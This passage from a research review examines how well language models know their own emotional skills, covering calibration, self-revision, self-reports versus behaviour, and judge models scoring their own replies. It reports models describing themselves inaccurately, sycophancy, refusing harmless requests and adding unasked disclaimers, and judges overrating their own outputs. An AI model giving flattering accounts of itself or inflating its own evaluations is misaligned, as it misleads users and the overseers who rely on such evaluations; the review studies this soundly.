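SimpleToM is the most interesting of these because its questions cover both what a person knows and what they will do as a result. In a typical story, a woman might carry a carton of sour milk to the till. The questions would be whether she knows it is sour and whether she will pay for it or complain. Jev got 89% of the questions about knowledge right but only 44% of those about behaviour, some of which are about whether the person's action was reasonable.

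The published counts show that most of Jev's confident mistakes on SimpleToM were about behaviour. Jev made 146 mistakes with confidence of 0.90 or above, but only 32 mistakes at any confidence on the questions about knowledge, so at least 114 of the 146 must have been about behaviour. Jev could tell that the woman didn't know about the milk, but was then often very sure of the wrong answer about what she would do.

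The same thing could happen with emotional support, where a model has to recognise how Dana feels and then predict how she will take a particular reply. Its confidence may be well founded for the first judgment but not the second. A developer who checked calibration only on emotion recognition wouldn't notice.

Jev is an unusual system, and its results may not carry over to chatbots. Chung and colleagues also tested more familiar models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, but compared them only on accuracy. The newest general-purpose models in the other studies are GPT-5, which was tested on pictures, and the 2025 models in the calibration study by Michael and colleagues. None of these studies shows how well today's leading models can identify which of their answers about emotions are wrong.

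### Asking a model to criticise its answer

A model that knows which of its answers are wrong should be able to improve some of them on a second try. This is harder than stating a confidence level, because the model has to find the mistake and also think of a better answer. Paech (2023) built such a test into the first version of EQ-Bench. The model read a short dialogue and rated how strongly one character would feel each of four emotions. Then, without any feedback on those ratings, it criticised them step by step and revised them.

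Here is a possible item of this kind. Dana tells her friend Marco that she is fine and has cleaned the flat twice. He says he never liked her partner anyway. She laughs and asks about his job. How hurt, relieved, amused and guilty does she feel at the end, each from 0 to 10?

Suppose a model answers 8 for hurt, 4 for relieved, 6 for amused and 2 for guilty. The original scoring first scales the four ratings to add up to 10, which gives 4, 2, 3 and 1. If the key is 6, 2, 1 and 1, the model is off by 2 points on hurt and 2 on amused. Its score for the item is 10 minus the total difference of 4, or 6.

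The model then critiques its own ratings. One critique might be that people often laugh to get past an awkward remark, which would lead the model to lower its rating for "amused" from 6 to 2. The scaled ratings would become 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 1.25, and the score would rise to 8. Another might be that the first ratings gave the laugh too little weight, which would lead the model to raise "amused" to 10 and lower "hurt" to 4. The score would then fall to 2. Both critiques would sound sensible, and the model has no way to check which is right.

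In 2023, Paech reported that models scored 9.3% higher on average after revising their ratings, although the effect was uneven. But the models gave their first ratings without any written reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from having their first chance to think the dialogue through, rather than from noticing mistakes.

The second version of EQ-Bench, which had 171 questions instead of 60 and a new scoring system, reversed the result. According to the developer's notes, revision improved the score only 8% of the time, and revised scores were 2.95% lower on average. The benchmark used the higher of each model's original and revised total scores, so the failed revisions had little effect on the published results. Revision is now off by default, mainly because it used a lot of computing for almost no benefit.

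It is hard to say why the result changed, because the questions, the scoring and the models all changed too. Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help models with emotions anyway. In EmoScene, five of the seven models scored lower when they reasoned before answering than when they answered at once. The score was macro F1, which gives all eight emotions equal weight.

The number of right answers a model starts with may also explain part of this. A model that revises every answer will correct some wrong ones and spoil some right ones, and a better model has more right ones to spoil. If 80 of 100 answers are right, and revision corrects a fifth of the wrong ones but spoils a tenth of the right ones, the model gains 4 right answers and loses 8. At the same rates, a weaker model with 50 right answers would gain 10 and lose 5.

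Chung and colleagues measured both effects in a related experiment, in which they added written reasons to Jev's answer options. When each answer came with its own reason, about 7% of the results changed from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. When they paired every answer with every reason, including mismatched ones, wrong-to-right changes stayed at about 7%, but right-to-wrong changes rose to 7.1%, which cancelled the benefit. This wasn't self-criticism, because the reasons came from outside, but a model that criticises itself also produces good and bad reasons and then has to consider them when choosing an answer.

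The obvious remedy is to revise only doubtful answers. If the model with 80 right answers revised just the 30 it was least sure of, and 15 of those were wrong, it would correct 3 wrong answers and change 1 or 2 right answers to wrong ones. That small gain depends on the model being less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones. If its confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right, only 6 of the 30 would be wrong, and revising would correct about 1 answer and make 2 or 3 wrong.

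## Whether models' descriptions of their emotional skills match their behaviour

When a model fills in a trait questionnaire, it describes what it usually does, such as noticing when someone is upset or thinking before it acts. Researchers who compare these descriptions with the model's behaviour mostly find only a weak relationship. The main exceptions are cases where researchers ask about one narrow behaviour in the same conversation in which it then occurs.

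Some studies do not check models' self-descriptions against their behaviour. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that models have coherent and fairly stable psychological profiles, but treats comparing those profiles with behaviour as out of scope.

### From a questionnaire item to a score

Giving a questionnaire to a model is easy. The researcher puts each statement in a prompt and asks the model to rate its agreement from 1 to 7. The researcher then reverses the scores of statements that describe the opposite trait and averages the ratings for each trait.

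In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) started with 260 statements from published questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. These are four of the 15 traits in a standard account of emotional intelligence as a set of personality traits, so this study bears most directly on whether models know their own emotional habits.

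One of the empathy statements is "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes." This doesn't suit a chatbot, which usually advises someone else who is upset. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore turned it into the claim that the model recommends trying to see things from the other person's side. They dropped statements that couldn't become advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, and kept 155.

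For each statement, a language model wrote 16 scenarios, each with two possible actions. For example, Dana's sister, who has a newborn, might forget Dana's birthday in the week after the breakup. Dana could ring to ask how her sister is coping, or tell her how much it hurt. The first action fits the statement.

Three people check that the dilemma is genuine and that one action is clear evidence for the statement and the other is clear evidence against it. Ten people then choose the action they prefer. The evaluated model answers Dana 20 times in its own words, and a judge model records which action each reply recommends. If 18 of the 20 replies recommend asking how the sister is coping, the model scores 90% on this scenario. If six of the ten people prefer that action, the human score is 60%.

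Taubenfeld and colleagues kept 2,262 scenarios after the checks. For each trait, they compared a model's average score on the scenarios to its average agreement with the statements.

### Cautious self-descriptions and impulsive advice

They tested 25 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. For the comparison with self-reports, they used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. When nearly everyone prefers the same action, a model may recommend it regardless of its general tendency, so a mismatch between its recommendation and its self-description wouldn't show that the self-description was wrong.

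All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, for example by agreeing that one should think before acting. Yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it. When a single model agreed more strongly with one statement than with another, its advice didn't reliably follow the first one more closely, and for several traits the trend was reversed.

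One scenario shows what impulsive advice looks like. A user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking it and sorting out the details later, while all the human annotators preferred to wait. (Because people agreed so strongly, this scenario wasn't part of the comparison with self-reports.)

A self-rating below 4 out of 7 can't be directly compared with an impulsive choice in over half the scenarios, so the finding about impulsiveness is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems. The scenarios were meant to be hard choices, and people preferred the impulsive action about 42% of the time. Someone can sincerely believe in thinking before acting and still favour the quick option in half of such cases. The models also had to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences, because most of them otherwise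 hedged. A user who received the hedged answer might well consider the model cautious.

The failure to rank the models correctly is stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on where the middle of either scale lies. However, the models may give such similar advice that self-reports have only small differences to predict. When Taubenfeld and colleagues pooled replies from ten models, at least 83% on average recommended the same action, even where people were evenly divided.

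### Modest self-ratings and good test results

Some models rate their own empathy low but do well on a test of emotional understanding. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave 11 models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which psychology students average about 45 out of 64. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12. But on the STEU, an ability test that asks which emotion fits a situation, these three scored between 71% and 80%, compared with 71% for psychology students.

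Williams and Rosman conclude that large models are good at understanding emotions but poor at sharing them. A simpler explanation is that many of the questionnaire's statements are about having feelings, which developers often train models not to claim. The scoring may also be at fault. Half of the 16 statements describe a lack of empathy and are scored in reverse, so a model that answered "never" to all 16 should score 32. Five of the 11 models scored zero, which would make sense if refusals counted as zero.

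Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tested self-efficacy, which is a person's belief that they can cope with problems. Ten models rated ten statements from 1 to 4, for a total between 10 and 40. Each model did this four times, once without a task and once after each of three tasks, which were answering three maths questions, answering three common-sense questions about social situations, and summarising three texts.

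Every model got all three social questions right, but their self-belief ratings afterwards ranged from 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31 for Grok 4 and the small Qwen3-4B. People average about 30. Because the models all scored the same on the questions, these results can't show whether self-belief rises with social skill. Three questions are also too few to establish that the models are equally skilled, since a model that usually gets 80% of such questions right would get all three right about half the time.

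The summaries varied in quality. Grok 4 again rated itself highest here, with 31, but it was one of only two models that missed details in both a non-medical text and the difficult medical one.

When Jackson and colleagues repeated exactly the same procedure, 95% of the item scores were identical all three times. But the ratings could change a great deal when the context changed. Qwen3-30B gave itself the minimum of 10 without a task and 30 after the maths questions. Gemma 3 27B rated itself 21 after the summaries, then lowered this to 10 when the researchers kept asking whether it was sure.

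Some of the statements also measure a model's confidence poorly. Nearly every model gave the lowest rating to the statement about getting what one wants despite opposition. A model may reject this statement because it sounds domineering, even if it can handle disagreement well.

### Comparing self-reports with human ratings

Models may describe themselves badly because the questionnaires ask about human traits. To test this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. Their answers grouped into five traits, which Contreras measured with the 100 items that fitted best.

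Contreras measured behaviour by giving each of the 25 models 20 everyday prompts five times, which produced 2,500 replies. Three judge models rated the replies on the five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of the replies. The table shows how strongly the three sources of ratings correlate across the models.

| Trait | What a high score means | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
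|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

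Models' self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 with people's ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). This isn't clearly worse than the correlation between people's self-reports and their behaviour, for which *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a range of roughly 0 to 0.20.

Noise in the human ratings explains only part of the weak result. People and judge models agreed fairly well about which models were guarded, so the models did differ, but their self-reports didn't reflect this. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average. After Contreras corrected for unreliable measurement, the correlations for four of the five traits were still between −0.18 and 0.26.

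Verbosity might be an exception, perhaps because extra text is easy to notice, but the evidence is weak. Its correlation of 0.40 is only borderline significant with 25 models, and the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

The questionnaire was internally consistent. Models that agreed with one item on a trait tended to agree with the others, and the five traits reappeared when Contreras split the data in half. But when Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short multiple-choice scenarios instead of statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the questionnaire (an average correlation of −0.07). A model's self-description can therefore be stable within one question format but change in another.

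The five traits don't include empathy, although responsiveness is fairly close to it. Twenty prompts are also a small sample of what people ask chatbots. The study still gives a strong reason not to blame the gap on human questionnaires alone.

### Why agreement with judge models is weak evidence

Models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who relied on judge models would conclude that models have a fair idea of how responsive they are, but people's ratings give little support for that conclusion.

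This result could arise if the model and the judge share a standard for what makes a good assistant. Suppose a model has learned in training that a responsive assistant gives a thorough, well-organised answer. It describes itself as very responsive and sends Dana a five-step plan for the coming week. A judge model with similar training rates the plan highly. Dana, who wanted somebody to ask how she was, finds it unresponsive. The self-report and the judge's rating agree because both rely on the same standard, and neither is evidence of how the reply affected Dana.

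The usual precautions wouldn't detect this. Using several judges doesn't help if they all share the standard. Contreras didn't have any judge rate models from its own developer, but that guards only against favouritism. The obvious surface features didn't explain the link either. The correlation between self-reports and judge models' ratings was 0.67 after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

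However, the evidence that judge models share a standard with the self-reports is weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.04, uncorrected for multiple tests. In tests of five unrelated traits, at least one would show a difference this significant by chance about 20% of the time. Contreras also calculated that if a single underlying quality drove all three sets of ratings, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should have been at least 0.32. The observed correlation of 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models, the gap could be due to chance.

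In general, a judge model's agreement with a self-report supports it only as far as the judge's ratings match people's. For responsiveness, the correlation between judges and people is 0.59, so they share only about 35% of their variation. Some of the rest is noise, but enough remains that a self-report could match the judges' ratings and not people's.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

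Two studies of self-reports, by largely the same research group, seem to conflict. In the first, *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 models questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then measured behaviour such as risk-taking in a card game, stereotyping, and sycophancy (here, changing an answer to agree with the user).

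Research on people suggests which traits should go with which behaviour. In the models, only about 24% of the links between self-rated traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had little consistent effect on its sycophancy.

In the second study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tried two changes with 11 models. First, they asked about a specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. The Big Five questionnaire might instead ask whether the model sees itself as cautious. Second, they ran the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, so the model's answers were still in its context when it acted.

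With both changes, self-reports predicted some behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict what they do. Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing, even in the same conversation. The table gives the correlations for the specific questions.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
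| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The negative figures for implicit bias mean that when a model reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, it tended to stereotype more. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people's stated and implicit attitudes can differ in the same way. Even so, users would be better off with no self-report than with one that misleads them.

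On sycophancy, the models gave fairly similar self-reports whether the task was in the same conversation or a separate one (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in the two settings was unrelated (−0.02). Having their own answers in the conversation apparently changed what they did. If a model has just told Dana that it intends to ask before giving advice, it may ask because that sentence is now part of the text it is continuing. This could improve replies, but it doesn't show what the model would do for a user who hadn't raised the subject.

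The two studies are therefore compatible. Han and colleagues used broad traits and separate conversations, which both make a link between self-descriptions and behaviour harder to find. A specific question isn't enough on its own. Taubenfeld and colleagues matched every statement to its scenarios, but their models gave advice without their questionnaire answers in view, and the gap remained.

For self-reports to match behaviour in a separate conversation, the behaviour must also be stable across conversations. Honesty was more stable than sycophancy, which may be why its link with self-reports largely survived. Even so, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall in separate conversations. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more consistent but didn't restore the link for any of the other nine.

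These correlations also measure something different from those of Contreras. Kocielnik and colleagues compared about 54 runs of the same model, varying the system prompt and the amount of randomness. A correlation of 0.67 means that a model's behaviour tended to vary with its self-report from run to run. It doesn't mean that a user could identify the most honest of several models by asking each one how honest it is. None of the four tasks involved comforting anyone, so it is unclear whether results for emotional support would be closer to those for honesty or those for sycophancy.

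### Whether the description is about the model itself

A model's description of itself, like its stated confidence, can be accurate without self-knowledge. If most chatbots give too much advice, a model that says it gives too much advice will probably be right, but so would someone who said the same about it without ever having used it.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour and then asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". Their nine evaluations covered behaviour such as sycophancy and lying under pressure, but not emotional support. In the sycophancy test, each model estimated how often it would abandon a right answer in each school subject when the user objected. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

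| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Correlation with its actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
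| The average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |

Models made better predictions when they saw the exact questions, but being asked about themselves didn't help. A model's predictions about itself fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 compared with 0.27). The larger models' predictions were no more specific to themselves.

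Asking models about "you" had a clear effect only on their estimates of harmful behaviour, which were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. Someone who wants to know how a chatbot might mistreat an upset user would therefore do better to ask it about chatbots in general, and better still to test its behaviour.

Training may explain why the descriptions are so similar and so favourable. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) compared 67 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a system for continuing text into an assistant. Agreement with statements about warmth, meaning and positive feelings rose in 62 of them, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main experiments measured only self-description, so they don't show that the models became kinder. If nearly every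 developer's training teaches models to describe themselves as warm, those descriptions give users little help in choosing between models.

Newer models do somewhat better on concrete working habits. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about 23 habits, such as when they ask the user for more information, and compared the answers with what the models did in everyday tasks. The models picked their own most common behaviour for 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 69.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 34.8%.

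However, random guessing is a weak baseline. Many models share the same habits, so a model that described a typical assistant would probably beat it too. To show self-knowledge, GPT-5.6 Terra would have to describe itself more accurately than another model could describe it.

There is some evidence that models can pass a test of this kind after special training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different attributes. In separate conversations, the models then reported how heavily they had weighted each attribute. Their reports correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without this training couldn't guess the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so general knowledge about preferences doesn't explain the result. The trained models may have learned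 facts about their preferences during training instead of observing how they made each choice, but that would be good enough for a user who only wants an accurate description.

Such a description is hard to keep up to date. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, and the models became better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in the records. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. A developer who used this method to teach a model how it usually replies to people like Dana would have to measure its replies again afterwards.

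## Whether models score their own replies fairly

To score its own reply to Dana fairly, a model only has to read it as it would read anyone else's. Many models fail to do this, but the bias is smaller than early measurements suggested, and some models score themselves more harshly than they score others.

A judge model shows self-preference when it rates its own reply higher than the reply's quality warrants, and family preference when it overrates replies from other models by the same developer.

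### Why a raw gap misleads

Suppose a judge model gives its own reply to Dana 8 out of 10 and the other models' replies an average of 6. The gap of 2 points looks like favouritism. But outside judges, who wrote none of the replies, give them 7.5 and 6. They also think the judge's reply is better, by 1.5 points, so only the rest of the gap may be self-preference:

Possible self-preference = (8 − 6) − (7.5 − 6) = 0.5

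The raw gap can also hide a bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models choose the better of two replies to each of 194 prompts. No judge evaluated its own text, so the experiment measured whether judges favored their own family. The table shows how often two of the judges preferred each family's replies, counting a tie as half.

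| | Qwen 2.5 judge | Yi 1.5 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Support for its own family | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Average support for the other families | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| Raw gap | 16.0 points | −0.4 points |
| Other judges' support for the same family | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Corrected gap | 7.6 points | 7.6 points |

After correcting for the other judges' ratings, the Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families by the same amount. The raw gap makes the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge look fair because the other judges also rated Qwen's replies highly and rated Yi's poorly. The corrected preference was 3.4 points for Llama 3.1 and 8.4 for Gemma 2, so all four families showed some preference for their own replies.

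### Three ways to correct for quality

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge's score for its own reply with a "gold judgment", a stand-in for the reply's true quality. In the example above, the gold judgment is 7.5, so the self-preference is 8 − 7.5 = 0.5.

When judges score replies out of ten, this calculation can make a lenient judge look biased towards itself. A judge that gave every reply half a point too much would appear to favour itself by 0.5. Having judges choose between two replies avoids the problem, because a judge can't favour both. The gold judgment is then the majority vote of three models that wrote neither reply (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3).

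The more serious weakness is that gold judges are usually language models too, and may share the preferences of the judge being tested. When Contreras had judge models and people rate how much padding replies contained, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with reply length, compared with only 0.44 for the people's ratings. A judge might give its own five-step plan for Dana an 8, while the gold judges give it 7.5 and Dana would give it 4. The measured self-preference would then be 0.5, although the judge overrated its reply by 4 points.

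Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, worry about a different error. A model that can't solve a problem often can't recognise a good solution either, so it will vote for many wrong answers, including its own. To allow for this, they use what they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline:

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, according to an answer key or gold judges.
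2. Ask the judge to choose between the two, and record the probability it gives to its own answer.
3. Replace its answer with one from another model that also did worse than the reference on this question, and ask again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the difference over many questions.

If a judge gives its own wrong answers a 48% chance of being the better answer, and other models' wrong answers a 43% chance, its self-preference is the difference of 5 points. The earlier approach would have counted all 48 points as self-preference.

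The third correction needs neither an answer key nor gold judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. For every answer, the researchers calculated:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

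If the outside judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2. Both are ranking the same answer, so its quality can't explain the difference. Ranking also removes the effect of leniency, because a judge can't put every answer first.

### Evidence that most self-preference is an artefact

Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline to four earlier experiments, covering 16 models, nine data sets and 37,448 comparisons. It removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remaining self-preference was statistically significant in only 51% of the combinations of judge and data set.

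For mathematics, the average reduction was about 99%. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, gave its own wrong solutions a 48% chance of being better than the right one, and gave other models' wrong solutions a slightly higher chance. Its judgments were close to random whoever had written the answer, so the 48% figure doesn't show a strong bias towards its own solutions.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models rate selections of story ingredients instead of written text. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200. Every model then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7, with the sources hidden. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly all the other judges also rated them highly.

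After Chae and colleagues allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything one of two scores. The judges still varied considerably around this average, so some may have scored themselves too high and others too low.

Judges in other experiments have also preferred other models' replies to their own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of replies that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored almost equally. Eight judges favoured their own replies, nine disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own reply, whichever order the two came in, only 19% of the time, compared with 42% for a reply picked in advance when both came from other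 models.

Yang and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first to remove the effect of the judge's general style preferences, but the subtraction can't do that. Either of the two replies could be the one picked in advance, so the second figure is on average half the share of comparisons in which the judge gives a consistent answer, whatever style it favors. A judge that favors bullet points and writes in them would therefore still look self-preferring. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the three "neutral" judges, scored near zero only because it changed its choice almost every time the order of the replies changed.

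### Evidence that a real bias remains

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour their own outputs even when the criteria are explicit. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a reply contains no commas or whether code passes a test. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failed outputs by the rate for unrelated models' failed outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

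On instructions such as the one about commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but few were clearly above it. On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20, partly because it judged 97% of all the tests correctly and so rarely passed other models' failures, which made the ratio's denominator small. Its own mistakes may also have been harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups. But the ratio for the open model gpt-oss-120B fell from 6 to between 1 and 2 in the two hardest groups, so difficulty explained much of its apparent bias.

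They also ran a test much like the Evaluator Quality Baseline, using HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. They included only criteria that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed, according to a vote of five judge models. GPT-5 was 1.30 times as likely to overlook its own failure as gpt-oss-120B's, and 1.46 times as likely to overlook its own as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Each comparison used the same criteria for both models, so the difficulty of the question can't explain the difference.

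Ansari and colleagues found that all eight judges favoured their own answers to doctors' questions, by an average of 1.22 positions out of a possible seven. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers | Answer Rank Bias | Other models' answers it ranked below its own | Score for its own answers compared with outside judges' (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
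| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

Different measures of fairness give very different results. Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the outside judges did, yet it ranked them above almost all the others, presumably because it scored every answer harshly. Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, but the other judges ranked them even lower.

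Answer Rank Bias is also limited, because an answer can't rank higher than first. Opus 5 ranked its own answer first almost every time, while outside judges ranked it second on average. Its bias of +0.97 was close to the maximum possible given that outside ranking, so it doesn't show that Opus 5 is a fairer judge than Sol.

The bias didn't depend on the scoring criteria. When Ansari and colleagues removed the criteria and asked only for a ranking, the bias still averaged +1.26. But they had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgments, so some judges may have been right about their own answers and the panel wrong.

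Awuni and colleagues made a small comparison with human judgments. Two researchers who couldn't see where the replies came from agreed on which reply was better in 248 of the comparisons that the judges had also made. Accounting for their verdicts barely changed the family preference.

### How far the two sides disagree

The figures of 89.6% and 1.22 positions don't conflict, and it would be wrong to take 89.6% off the 1.22, because the two studies started from different measurements. Roytburg and colleagues started with every vote a judge gave to its own wrong answer, and showed that most of these votes had nothing to do with who wrote the answer. Ansari and colleagues started with the difference between a judge and the outside panel, so they never counted ordinary mistakes as self-preference.

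The choice of judges matters too. Most of those in the study by Roytburg and colleagues were small or are now old, and the excess tended to grow with the size of the model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, these are the results for five versions of Qwen 2.5:

| Parameters | Probability given to its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
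|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32 billion | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72 billion | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

The last figure is based on only 50 questions because the larger models gave fewer wrong answers. All five excesses were still statistically significant, and the finding that all eight of the 2026 models favoured themselves is consistent with a bias that grows with ability.

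The experiment with story ingredients removed the models' wording and style. If judges favour their own writing because of its style, the bias should disappear in that experiment and return when they judge prose. The result therefore narrows down the cause but doesn't show that self-preference in written replies is an artefact.

Early reports greatly exaggerated self-preference, but a real difference remains for many judges, including strong ones. Whether it counts as bias depends partly on the definition, because all these methods would also detect a judge that has unusual taste and writes to suit it, even if it had no tendency to favour its own work as such. The effect is the same in either case for someone choosing a chatbot from a ranking.

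### Self-recognition, familiar text and labels

One proposed cause of self-preference is self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On code, the judges' self-preference ratio was 1.88 for their own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. This fits the theory, but the judges could also have been more inclined to claim work they already thought was good.

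The best-known evidence for self-recognition has weakened. A 2024 experiment with news summaries found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their baseline, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summary than for another model's.

The medical rankings also suggest that recognition isn't the main cause. Ansari and colleagues tested two models from each developer, and found that judges placed their family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each judge's own answer, but it is possible to separate the two effects. Let *s* be how much higher a judge places its own answer than judges from other families do, and *f* the same for its sibling's answer. The sibling is one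 of the seven outside judges, so:

*s* − *f* ÷ 7 = 1.22

(*s* + *f*) ÷ 2 = 1.27

By this measure, judges favoured their own answers by about 1.4 positions and their siblings' answers by about 1.2. Self-recognition could explain this only if models often mistook a sibling's text for their own.

Familiarity is a simpler explanation for why a judge's scores depend on whether a reply comes from its own model family. Models from one developer have similar training and write alike, so each can predict the other's text well (the text has low perplexity). Awuni and colleagues measured this using the probability a judge assigned to each token of a reply. The typical probability was about 50% for replies from the judge's own family and 25% for other replies. Controlling for this difference reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%.

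They warn against reading the 61% as the share that familiarity causes. Similar training could make a reply both predictable to a judge and good by that judge's standards, without one leading to the other. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference on code remained even among the outputs each judge found most predictable, with a ratio of 1.48, compared with only 1.03 on HealthBench. To settle whether familiarity is a cause, researchers would have to vary how predictable replies are without changing their quality.

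The third proposed cause is a visible label, and two experiments on it seem to conflict. Chae and colleagues showed judges story selections that they had previously scored about equally, and labeled each as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half the labels were false. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, by an average of 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, and the true source made no difference. Most judges raised their scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for selections labeled as another model's. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores under the second label but did not raise them under the first.

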